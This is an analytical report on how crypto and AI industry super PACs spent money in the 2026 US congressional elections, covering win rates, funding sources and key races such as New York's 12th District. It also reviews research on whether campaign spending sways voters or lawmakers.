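The method suited primaries better than general elections because fewer people vote in primaries, and the candidates share a party, so voters cannot use the party label to choose between them. Crypto PACs together spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

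Fairshake's largest primary expense was $12.2 million for Barry Moore, a Republican running for the Senate in Alabama. It spent another $7.2 million on Andy Barr in Kentucky. Both men won their primaries and then their Senate seats. In Texas, two House Democratic incumbents, Al Green and Christian Menefee, competed for one seat. Protect Progress was by far the largest spender in that race. By late May, when Menefee had already won, it had spent nearly $5 million to elect him. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) found that no other outside group had spent as much on House primaries up to then.

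The crypto super PACs' main failure was in Illinois. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the March Senate primary, but she won it by nearly 8 points and took the seat in November. Crypto groups also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in Illinois and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida, and both won their House seats. Matt Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, that the two industries mostly lost in Illinois.

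The money may have given some opponents an issue to run on. Lang and Price reported that several progressive candidates successfully attacked their rivals over links to crypto. White was more cautious after the spring primaries and thought the industry might simply have opposed strong candidates.

### One record, two win rates

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. In an article of 13 November, White described nearly the same record much less favorably.

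| Fairshake alone, 2026 | Won | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's own count | 86 | 93 | 92% |
| White: candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| White: competitive races | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| White: both groups together | 84 | 92 | 91% |

White calls a general election competitive if the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections, rates it a toss-up or leaning to one side, and a primary competitive if polling was close.

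White and Fairshake nearly agree on the number of wins. Their win rates differ because of 74 races that Fairshake's candidates were expected to win. The rate is 56 percent without those races, and including them raises it to 91 percent even if the network's money had no effect on any of them.

That increase also costs little. In 26 seats, crypto PACs made nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 each. At that price, 74 safe races would cost $11.1 million, or 7 percent of Fairshake's spending. The actual sums varied, but a network could raise its win rate by 35 points this way with a small part of its budget.

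White found that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to candidates who lost. The Ohio loss was only one of 92 races, but it took over a third of the money. The three losses in competitive general elections (Husted, Steil and Huizenga) cost $58.6 million. Adding the failed campaigns against Stratton, Ford and Gilbert brings the total for the six races to about $73 million, or 47 percent of the $154.5 million.

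White's figures for all crypto PACs show the same pattern. These figures count a candidate's primary and general election separately. The second group in the table also includes a few underdogs.

| All crypto PACs, by 13 November | Spent on winning side | Spent on losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites, primaries | $28.1 million (49 races) | None |
| Favourites, general elections | $10.4 million (31 races) | None |
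| Competitive races and underdogs, primaries | $30.8 million (11 races) | $17.9 million (6 races) |
| Competitive races and underdogs, general elections | $13.5 million (1 race) | $69.5 million (7 races) |

In total, the side the super PACs backed won 92 of 105 contests, or 88 percent, but only $82.8 million of the $170.2 million, or 49 percent, was spent on the winning side. Neither percentage measures how many results the industry changed.

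White's measures also have weaknesses. The dollar figure depends heavily on Ohio. If Husted had won and nothing else had changed, the share of Fairshake's money behind losing candidates would have fallen from about half to about 13 percent. The competitive group is also small. If all 18 races had been coin tosses, the network would have had about a 41 percent chance of winning ten or more. So winning 10 of 18 is what one might expect if the money had no effect, but 18 races are too few to rule out that it helped.

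Another problem with the ratings is that early spending might help a candidate so much that forecasters no longer consider the race close. White's method would then count the race as safe and attribute none of the result to the money. This is more plausible in a primary where Fairshake spent millions than in a district where it spent $150,000 on a long-serving incumbent.

When White published these figures, one primary and two general elections were still undecided, all involving favourites in safe or likely seats. Crypto PACs had spent about $0.9 million on the three contests, or 0.5 percent of the total. Even if all three were Fairshake races, losing them all would lower the overall win rate White calculated from 91 to 88 percent, and winning them all would raise it to 92 percent. The results could not change the record in competitive races or noticeably alter the split in dollars.

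What counts as a win is also debatable. Crypto PACs backed four favourites who won their primaries and then lost in November. The $1.8 million the PACs spent on them in the primaries appears on the winning side of the table because they won those races. Different ways of counting such cases may explain why Fairshake reported seven losses and White reported eight.

### The industry's answer

Fairshake has said little about Ohio. It has publicly emphasized the 92 percent figure and the Nebraska result. Vetter also warned the next Congress, telling Reuters that members would have a choice to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". Shortly before the results, Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said that crypto's position compared with two years earlier was "night and day".

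The industry can make a better case for its spending than the win rate by arguing that Fairshake benefits from supporting candidates in safe seats even if it doesn't change the result. A member who wins easily may stay in Congress for decades, and $150,000 is a modest price for goodwill over that time. Lang and Price noted that crypto-friendly lawmakers elected with the industry's help in 2024 later came together to pass the stablecoin law. By this reasoning, the spending in the 74 safe races was meant to maintain relationships, so it doesn't matter that the candidates would have won anyway.

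But that defence weakens the boast. If the safe races were about relationships, winning them doesn't show that Fairshake can defeat its enemies, which is what a win rate seems to measure. The relationships also lost some of their value when Republicans lost the House. Hill kept his seat, but a Democrat will take over the committee he chaired.

Fairshake still had $67.4 million after the election, enough to try again. That was less than half of what it had in July 2025 but nearly seven times what it spent against Porter.

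## How did the AI super PACs use their money, and did their candidates win?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, a little under half of what the crypto groups spent. Most of it went to primaries, and very little to the close general elections that decided who controls Congress. A16z's founders provided most of the money for one network, Leading the Future. Its main target lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but the winner had co-sponsored the AI safety law that the target had backed. In November, its side lost the general election it spent the most on, a Senate race in South Carolina.

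White's $79 million total covers 68 House and Senate seats and includes spending by two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Its rival, Public First, spent between $23 million and $26 million, depending on the tracker. The remaining $15 million to $18 million came from smaller groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, which supports stronger AI rules, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

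### Leading the Future's structure and funds

Leading the Future is run by Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who was Andrew Cuomo's chief of staff when Cuomo was governor of New York. It is structured like Fairshake. A main committee collects the money and passes most of it to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Another super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns.

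Working with both parties caused friction with President Trump's allies. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* described a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council, as an attempt to solve that problem. White House adviser David Sacks backed the group, which planned to grade lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

Leading the Future's announcements about its funds were always much larger than the sums in its super PACs' filings.

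| Date | Announced by the network | Found in filings or reported later |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over $100 million in initial funding | |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised, $70 million in hand | Main committee raised $50.3 million; the three super PACs held $49.7 million |
| End of March 2026 | Over $140 million raised | Main committee raised another $25 million and held about $51 million |
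| End of June 2026 | | Main committee held $31.5 million after sending $20 million to its two arms |
| Late October 2026 | | Whole network held $34 million |
| After the election | | Just over $20 million left |

The 2025 figures come from NOTUS, which noted that the larger totals included affiliated nonprofits. By April, the announced $140 million was about $65 million more than the amount in the filings. Unless most of that difference was pledges, the nonprofit Build American AI had a budget comparable to those of the super PACs, and outsiders cannot check it. The main committee gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025.

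The super PACs took in about $76 million, spent $37.6 million on candidates for Congress and had some $20 million left, so roughly $18 million went elsewhere. That includes the $5 million for the nonprofit and $3 million for American Mission Florida, a committee for state politics. Staff, polling and other overheads probably account for much of the rest.

It is also hard to tell whom the network paid. American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, a new Delaware company, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The payments covered work ranging from ad production to consulting, which suggests that the two companies passed money on to other firms.

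In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that both arms were hiding the real recipients of their spending. It alleged that over 90 percent of the money had gone through such companies (Birnbaum, 2026). Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

### How much of the money came from a16z

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. All other donors together gave about $850,000. Ron Conway gave $500,000, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000. The remaining $100,000 appears to be from Perplexity, an AI search company.

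Citation Needed reports that the network raised $80.8 million in total, but that figure seems to count a $5 million transfer from the main committee to Think Big as new money. Without the transfer, the total is just under $76 million, which matches the sum of the named gifts. a16z's founders therefore supplied two-thirds of the money and the Brockmans one-third.

The dependence grew in the election year. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that all $25 million the main committee raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its founders. The committee's total for the cycle has stayed at about $75 million since then, so it seems to have attracted no other large gift before the election. That is a narrow base for a group that introduced itself as a coalition of leading AI companies. Without the founders' $50 million, its super PACs would have had under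 $26 million, less than Public First's super PACs had raised by the end of September.

### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its lead super PAC is also called Public First. One arm, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans. A nonprofit, Public First Action, oversees all three.

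The nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It had disclosed only one donor, the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million early in the year on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

Public First had enough money from other donors to keep to this condition. By the end of September, the nonprofit had sent about $24 million to the three super PACs, according to three of Transformer's trackers, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. Donors other than Anthropic had given it about $60 million. The condition still doesn't completely separate Anthropic's money from the elections, because a restricted gift can pay for research and lobbying that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from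 its unrestricted money.

Anthropic's employees faced no such restriction on their own gifts. They gave $3.15 million of the $4.9 million that the lead super PAC raised, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave smaller sums.

Public First is less open than Leading the Future about who pays for its advertisements. Its super PACs had raised $29.7 million by the end of September, about four-fifths of it from the nonprofit itself, which names almost none of its donors. Nearly all the money in Leading the Future's super PACs came from people named in the filings. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First's reliance on undisclosed donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* mentioned critics who think Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business.

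### The primary in New York's 12th District

The two networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, than on any other race. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary winner could expect to win the seat. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, joined the race in October 2025. The following month Leading the Future promised to stop him and to "aggressively oppose" other politicians like him.

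Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores over immigration enforcement instead of AI. He had worked for Palantir, whose software helps US immigration authorities, and in a Manhattan Democratic primary, attacking him over that was more promising than attacking him over a law on AI safety. Bores cited ethical concerns when he left the company, according to Fortune (2026). The attack was odd coming from this network, because one of its donors, Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Public First also avoided the subject of AI. Particle News described both networks' advertisements in the 2026 primaries as mostly about immigration, Trump and health care.

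Leading the Future faced little opposing spending at first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Public First was only starting to respond with $450,000. Public First had spent hardly any more by the end of March.

Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit and another $3.3 million from the lead super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Four Anthropic employees gave the lead super PAC about $2.1 million from 8 to 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the vote, the super PAC transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy.

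Published totals for the race range from $21 million to over $40 million, mainly because they cover different groups.

| Who paid | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $13.2 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, the super PAC of crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | For Bores | Nearly $2 million |
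| Other groups that favour AI regulation | For Bores | About $2 million to $4 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The trackers agree on Leading the Future's spending, which Transformer's *Think Big* lists as $8.16 million. Lower figures, such as Newsday's $7.6 million, were probably incomplete counts from before the vote. The trackers disagree on Public First's spending, which Citation Needed lists as $13.2 million and Transformer as $15.03 million, perhaps because they treat amended or duplicate filings differently. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total of $21.3 million for both networks, which fits the lower figure. On either count, Public First spent more than one and a half times as much as Leading the Future.

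The $19 million figure for spending in support of Bores includes money from Larsen's group and others as well as Public First. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* used FEC data to put that side's total at $19.26 million. According to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, Bloomberg's money and other outside spending brought the race's total to over $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

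OpenAI's president gave to Leading the Future personally, and a16z's founders gave twice as much. Anthropic's own gift was not supposed to pay for election spending. Some headlines still presented the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) said the two companies had spent the money.

### Who won, and what he thinks about AI

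Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1 percent of the vote to 35 percent for Bores, a margin of about 5,000 votes. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI money. He had once worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Governor Hochul and former mayor Bloomberg all endorsed him. Bloomberg's $10 million alone was more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long record in Democratic politics.

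Lasher and Bores differed little on AI safety. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike Bores, he also supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies interested in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### What each side claimed the race proved

Leading the Future got the result it wanted but didn't celebrate. Its election-night statement didn't name Bores and promised to support candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that an unnamed person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

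Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety movement, because it had shown how much money the movement could raise. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which gives some support to that claim. Carson also said pressure from his network had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the network.

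Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, thought Leading the Future had helped Bores by attacking him. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The day before the vote, Piper (2026) had argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's method does not work for AI.

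Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to think Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher's moratorium could hurt the industry more.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the talk of a strategic victory. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. In his view, Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and had failed.

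Neither Calvin's account nor a claim that the attack beat Bores is easy to prove. Bores rose in the polls after Leading the Future targeted him, but other groups were spending over $19 million to help him in the same months, so either the attack itself or the money it provoked may have made him famous. Bores lost by 5,000 votes, so he would have tied if about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had switched to him. Advertisements costing $8.2 million could have moved that many votes, but so could Bloomberg's advertisements or Nadler's endorsement.

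Leading the Future spent more than a fifth of its campaign money opposing one sponsor of the RAISE Act, and another sponsor won, though the spending may not have caused that result. If the group also wanted to frighten other lawmakers, it weakened the threat by letting them know it probably wouldn't do the same again.

### The other primaries

Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money against. It spent the other $29.4 million supporting candidates, and most of them got between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million in support.

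It did well in the early contests. Its candidates Melissa Bean in Illinois, Chris Gober in Texas and Clay Fuller in Georgia all won by April. The main exception was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman convicted in a fraud scandal, who lost in Illinois after Think Big spent $1.4 million on him. Fortune (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million attacking Jackson, but the FEC data in Transformer's tracker contain no such spending.

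Many of these primaries were in districts where one party nearly always wins, so the network could gain influence by helping to choose a member of Congress without paying for an expensive general election. In the spring, for example, it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican seats in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News. All three faced Republican challengers. Among Democrats, Think Big gave most of its support to incumbents, including $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres of New York, whom the founders had also supported over crypto. Two other incumbents it supported, Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, won their primaries in the spring.

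Public First used a similar approach on a smaller scale. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic incumbent in North Carolina, who won her primary. Defending Our Values spent $7.9 million on Republican contests, including nearly $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz in Texas. The two networks rarely opposed each other after the New York race. The Information found in late June that they were not yet on opposite sides in any other race.

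By White's count, AI groups as a whole spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic total was spent on the Bores race in New York, including attacks on him. Without that race, the groups spent more to benefit Republicans.

Leading the Future spent more supporting Republicans ($18.8 million) than Democrats ($10.6 million), while Public First spent about two-thirds of its money supporting Democrats.

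### Little money for close races in the autumn

Leading the Future started the autumn with plenty of money but had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all of it in the preceding few days.

Sledge used FEC records and independent race ratings to find that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. That was about $3 million of the $59.2 million the two networks had spent, which included $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on general elections. Leading the Future spent roughly $2.3 million of the $3 million, all in the South Carolina Senate race. The networks spent more in the last days before the vote, but the final share for contested general elections was probably no more than about a tenth. By comparison, crypto super PACs put about half of their money into competitive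 general elections.

Leading the Future never explained why it held back. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew had support from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, commissioned the poll. People also often overstate how much a fact they have just heard would affect their vote.

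Caution may have played a part, as well as public opinion. Attacking a candidate in a close race makes an enemy if that candidate wins. The network needs votes from both parties for a federal AI law, so it has a reason to avoid such fights, especially when Democrats look likely to win Congress.

### South Carolina and the other results

In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent heavily to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. This was the AI industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the spending against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won with 51.1 percent of the vote to Graham's 46.7 percent.

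Estimates of the spending on Graham rose as more filings came in. White counted nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, Sataua reported $4.8 million later that day, and Citation Needed reported $5.2 million by December. The total includes spending in Graham's primary runoff. Building the Future spent $2.51 million of it, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*, and spent nothing on anyone else. American Mission spent the rest.

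Supporting Graham through a committee devoted to data centres was risky in 2026. On the day she lost, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). That does not prove the issue cost her the seat, since Republicans without AI money also lost in states they usually win.

The table lists other notable races in which the two networks had supported a candidate at some point in the cycle.

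| Race | Network | Candidate it helped | Spending over the cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $310,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $1.6 million | Lost |
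| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $263,000 | Won |

Much of this money went to primaries. The spending for Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts came before they were nominated. Singer's probably did too, since Defending Our Values had made nearly all its payments by the end of September, and his total includes $740,000 spent attacking a Republican rival. All four won their nominations, but most of them lost in November. Flint's defeat also undermined the plan to win safe seats cheaply, because Montana's 1st District had seemed reliably Republican when Leading the Future chose him.

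In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. He lost his seat to Rutinel, who had written a state AI law. Larsen's super PAC had earlier spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in his primary.

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidates had mixed results. Most Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost, so the losses had more to do with party than with anyone's position on AI.

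Leading the Future did better in safe seats. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in those seats, according to WIRED reporting cited by Stan. As with Fairshake's safe races, the wins are weak evidence that the network can decide an election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

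Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. He said this even though his company's president had provided a third of the largest network's money. A spokesman for Public First claimed that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away". The filings only partly support this. The founders and the Brockmans appear to have given the super PACs nothing more after February, but the network hardly needed more money when it was leaving so much unspent. The $20 million or so that remains is a little over half of what it spent on candidates in 2026.

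## Can money on this scale change elections or the behaviour of lawmakers?

The losses of 2026 show that a rich super PAC can fail, but its donors can benefit even when their favoured candidates lose. Advertisements may persuade some voters, donations may get the donor a meeting, and lawmakers may change their votes because they fear the super PAC will attack them. Researchers have found small effects on voters in general elections and a clear effect on meetings, but the effect of fear on lawmakers' votes is much harder to measure.

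| How the money might work | Evidence that would show an effect |
|---|---|
| Persuading voters | Similar voters choose differently after seeing different amounts of advertising |
| Gaining access | The same request for a meeting succeeds more often when it comes from a donor |
| Deterring lawmakers | Lawmakers seeking re-election change their votes, while similar colleagues who are retiring do not |

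### Why win rates prove little

A high win rate is weak evidence of influence because donors often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, as Fairshake did in most of its 2026 races. Win rates can also understate influence, since a group that helps only allies at risk of losing will back many losers even if its advertisements gain votes in every race.

Credit is also hard to divide when several donors support the same candidate. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* looked at the 65 congressional races in which Fairshake's network spent money for the 2024 elections. In 61 of them, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, or its employees had also given or spent money. Some of those sums may have been trivial, but in the 29 races where Fairshake's main committee spent $40.7 million, AIPAC's side spent $32.1 million.

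White wrote that crypto's 2024 spending "helped install at least six new pro-crypto Senators". The six did win, but their victories alone do not show how many would have lost without the spending. To find out, researchers have to compare voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not.

### What television advertising does in a general election

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) is the largest such comparison. It covers over 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, and counts how many more broadcast advertisements one party aired than the other in the last two months of the campaign.

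Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which would make the advertisements look more effective than they are. To address this, the researchers also compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. For example, Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and both gave the Republican Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012. But Indiana County is in the Pittsburgh market and Cambria County is in the Johnstown-Altoona one. If a party advertises more heavily in one market and then gains ground only in the county in that market, the advertising is a likely cause. As a check, the researchers tested whether future advertising appeared to affect earlier results and found that it did not.

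| Office | Gain in vote share from airing 100 more advertisements than the opponent | People who could not place the candidates on a left-right scale |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 points | 15% |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points | 37% |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 points | 47% |

Advertising had more effect where people knew less about the candidates. For state treasurers, whom few voters can name, the same lead of 100 advertisements added about 0.35 points. The advertisements seem to have worked mainly by changing people's minds, because Sides and colleagues found little sign that advertising changed which party's supporters turned out.

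By one estimate, gaining a vote through advertising costs about $200 in a Senate race, so spending $2 million more than the other side would bring about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a very close election. At the same price, the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio would have gained 320,000 votes, but only if Sherrod Brown's side had aired nothing in reply. The estimate also uses 2016 prices, and super PACs usually pay more than candidates for the same airtime.

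In these estimates, the effect of advertising depends on how many more advertisements one party airs than the other, so neither gains anything if both air 5,000. Sides and colleagues found that very heavy advertising rarely produces a large lead, because the opponent usually matches it.

Experiments give an even lower estimate. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and similar studies with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacts some voters and leaves out others chosen at random, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Because the choice is random, the result cannot be due to campaigns picking voters who were easy to persuade.

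In the 40 earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people. The margin of error ran from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true effect could be zero. The nine new studies, which tested conversations on voters' doorsteps, found an average effect of zero.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Sides and colleagues estimate that a lead of 500 advertisements in a Senate race gains a candidate about 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is within the experiments' margin of error. The experiments also provide little evidence about television, because only two of the estimates from the weeks before a general election came from television advertising, and neither was precise.

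Advertising early does not seem to have a lasting effect on voters. In one television experiment that Kalla and Broockman included, advertisements aired months before the election moved voters by 5.4 points at first, but researchers found no effect when they measured again later. Persuasion near election day seemed possible when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify voters who would object to them, which takes more research than buying airtime across a whole state.

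### Primaries and little-known candidates

Advertising should work better in primaries, where voters have no party label to follow, but there is much less evidence. Sides and colleagues did not count primary advertisements. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 4.5 points in primary experiments, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to 10.4. That average comes from only seven estimates, none for television, and a few small experiments with very large estimates pulled it up. The two most precise estimates were 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail.

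The difference between those numbers matters in a race like the one Alex Bores lost by about four points. If the attack on him moved every voter group by 1.4 points, it did not change the result, but an effect of 4.5 points would have been enough to beat him. Present research cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, let alone the price per vote in a House primary.

The results for ballot measures, which also appear without party labels, are firmer. Campaign contact moved voters by an average of 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0. This supports the idea that people are easier to persuade when they cannot rely on party, but it does not prove that $10 million of television advertising will beat a well-known candidate in a primary.

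### Donors get meetings more easily

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment that changed only a few words in an email (Kalla and Broockman 2016, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*). The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices to each meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns.

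The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three and emailed every office the same request. The email to one randomly chosen office in each group described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other two described them as "local constituents". They then recorded the most senior person each office offered.

| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
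|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but far more likely to get one with somebody important. About eight of the 64 offices that heard from "donors" offered the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

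It was enough for the emails to say that the visitors gave to campaigns, without saying that they had given to the member they wanted to meet. A lawmaker might hope for a first gift, or want to stop the donor from helping an opponent. The experiment is therefore relevant to super PAC donors, who may never have spent anything on the lawmaker they are calling.

The donors in the experiment were ordinary people. None was named Koch or Soros or mentioned a huge super PAC gift, the researchers noted in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, and they thought big donors would gain access even more readily. That is plausible for a16z, but the effect of the firm's gifts is hard to separate from that of its size. Officials would probably take calls from one of the world's largest technology investors even if it gave nothing. The firm also has lobbyists who used to work in Congress. *The Political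 Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists charitable giving, political connections and public advocacy among the other ways large companies gain influence.

Large political donations do not always secure a meeting with an official. By July 2024 the firm had given Fairshake $47 million, but the founders still had not met Gary Gensler. Gensler was appointed, not elected, so he had less reason than a member of Congress to court or fear a donor.

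The experiment also could not show whether better access changed how lawmakers voted, because Congress never voted on the chemical bill. Only nine lawmakers signed on to the bill during the experiment, and the share who did was the same in both groups.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

If political gifts reliably bought votes in Congress, companies should give much more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated it with figures for the 2000 elections. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence companies and people linked to them gave $13.2 million, and the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry.

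Some estimates of the return on political giving are implausibly high. By one estimate, $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth over $5 billion across five years. If such returns were common, nearly every large company would be seeking them. Yet 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies did not have a PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit.

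Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the supposed returns on political donations mostly don't exist. They reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC gifts and votes in Congress, and in about three out of four tests the gifts had no clear effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected one. They also ran their own test using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for voting its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they followed the same members over time, the effect of the money disappeared.

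In their view, most donors give for the same reasons people give to charity. They care about the cause, or a friend asked them. This describes someone who gives $100 to a candidate better than it describes a venture capital firm.

Their data also come from a period when PAC gifts were small and super PACs did not exist. a16z and its founders gave almost nine times as much in the 2026 cycle as the whole defence industry gave for the 2000 elections, before adjusting for inflation. Even so, the $115.5 million they gave is only about 0.1 percent of the money the firm manages. Tullock's puzzle applies to a16z too, because it is unclear why they would not give ten times more if the money works so well.

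A newer study, *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed how House Democrats voted in 2025 on two crypto bills, the GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act. For every extra $1,000 a member had received from crypto interests, the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act rose by 0.2 percent. For an extra $100,000, the odds rose by about 22 percent, which would move a member from a 50 percent chance of voting yes to about 55 percent.

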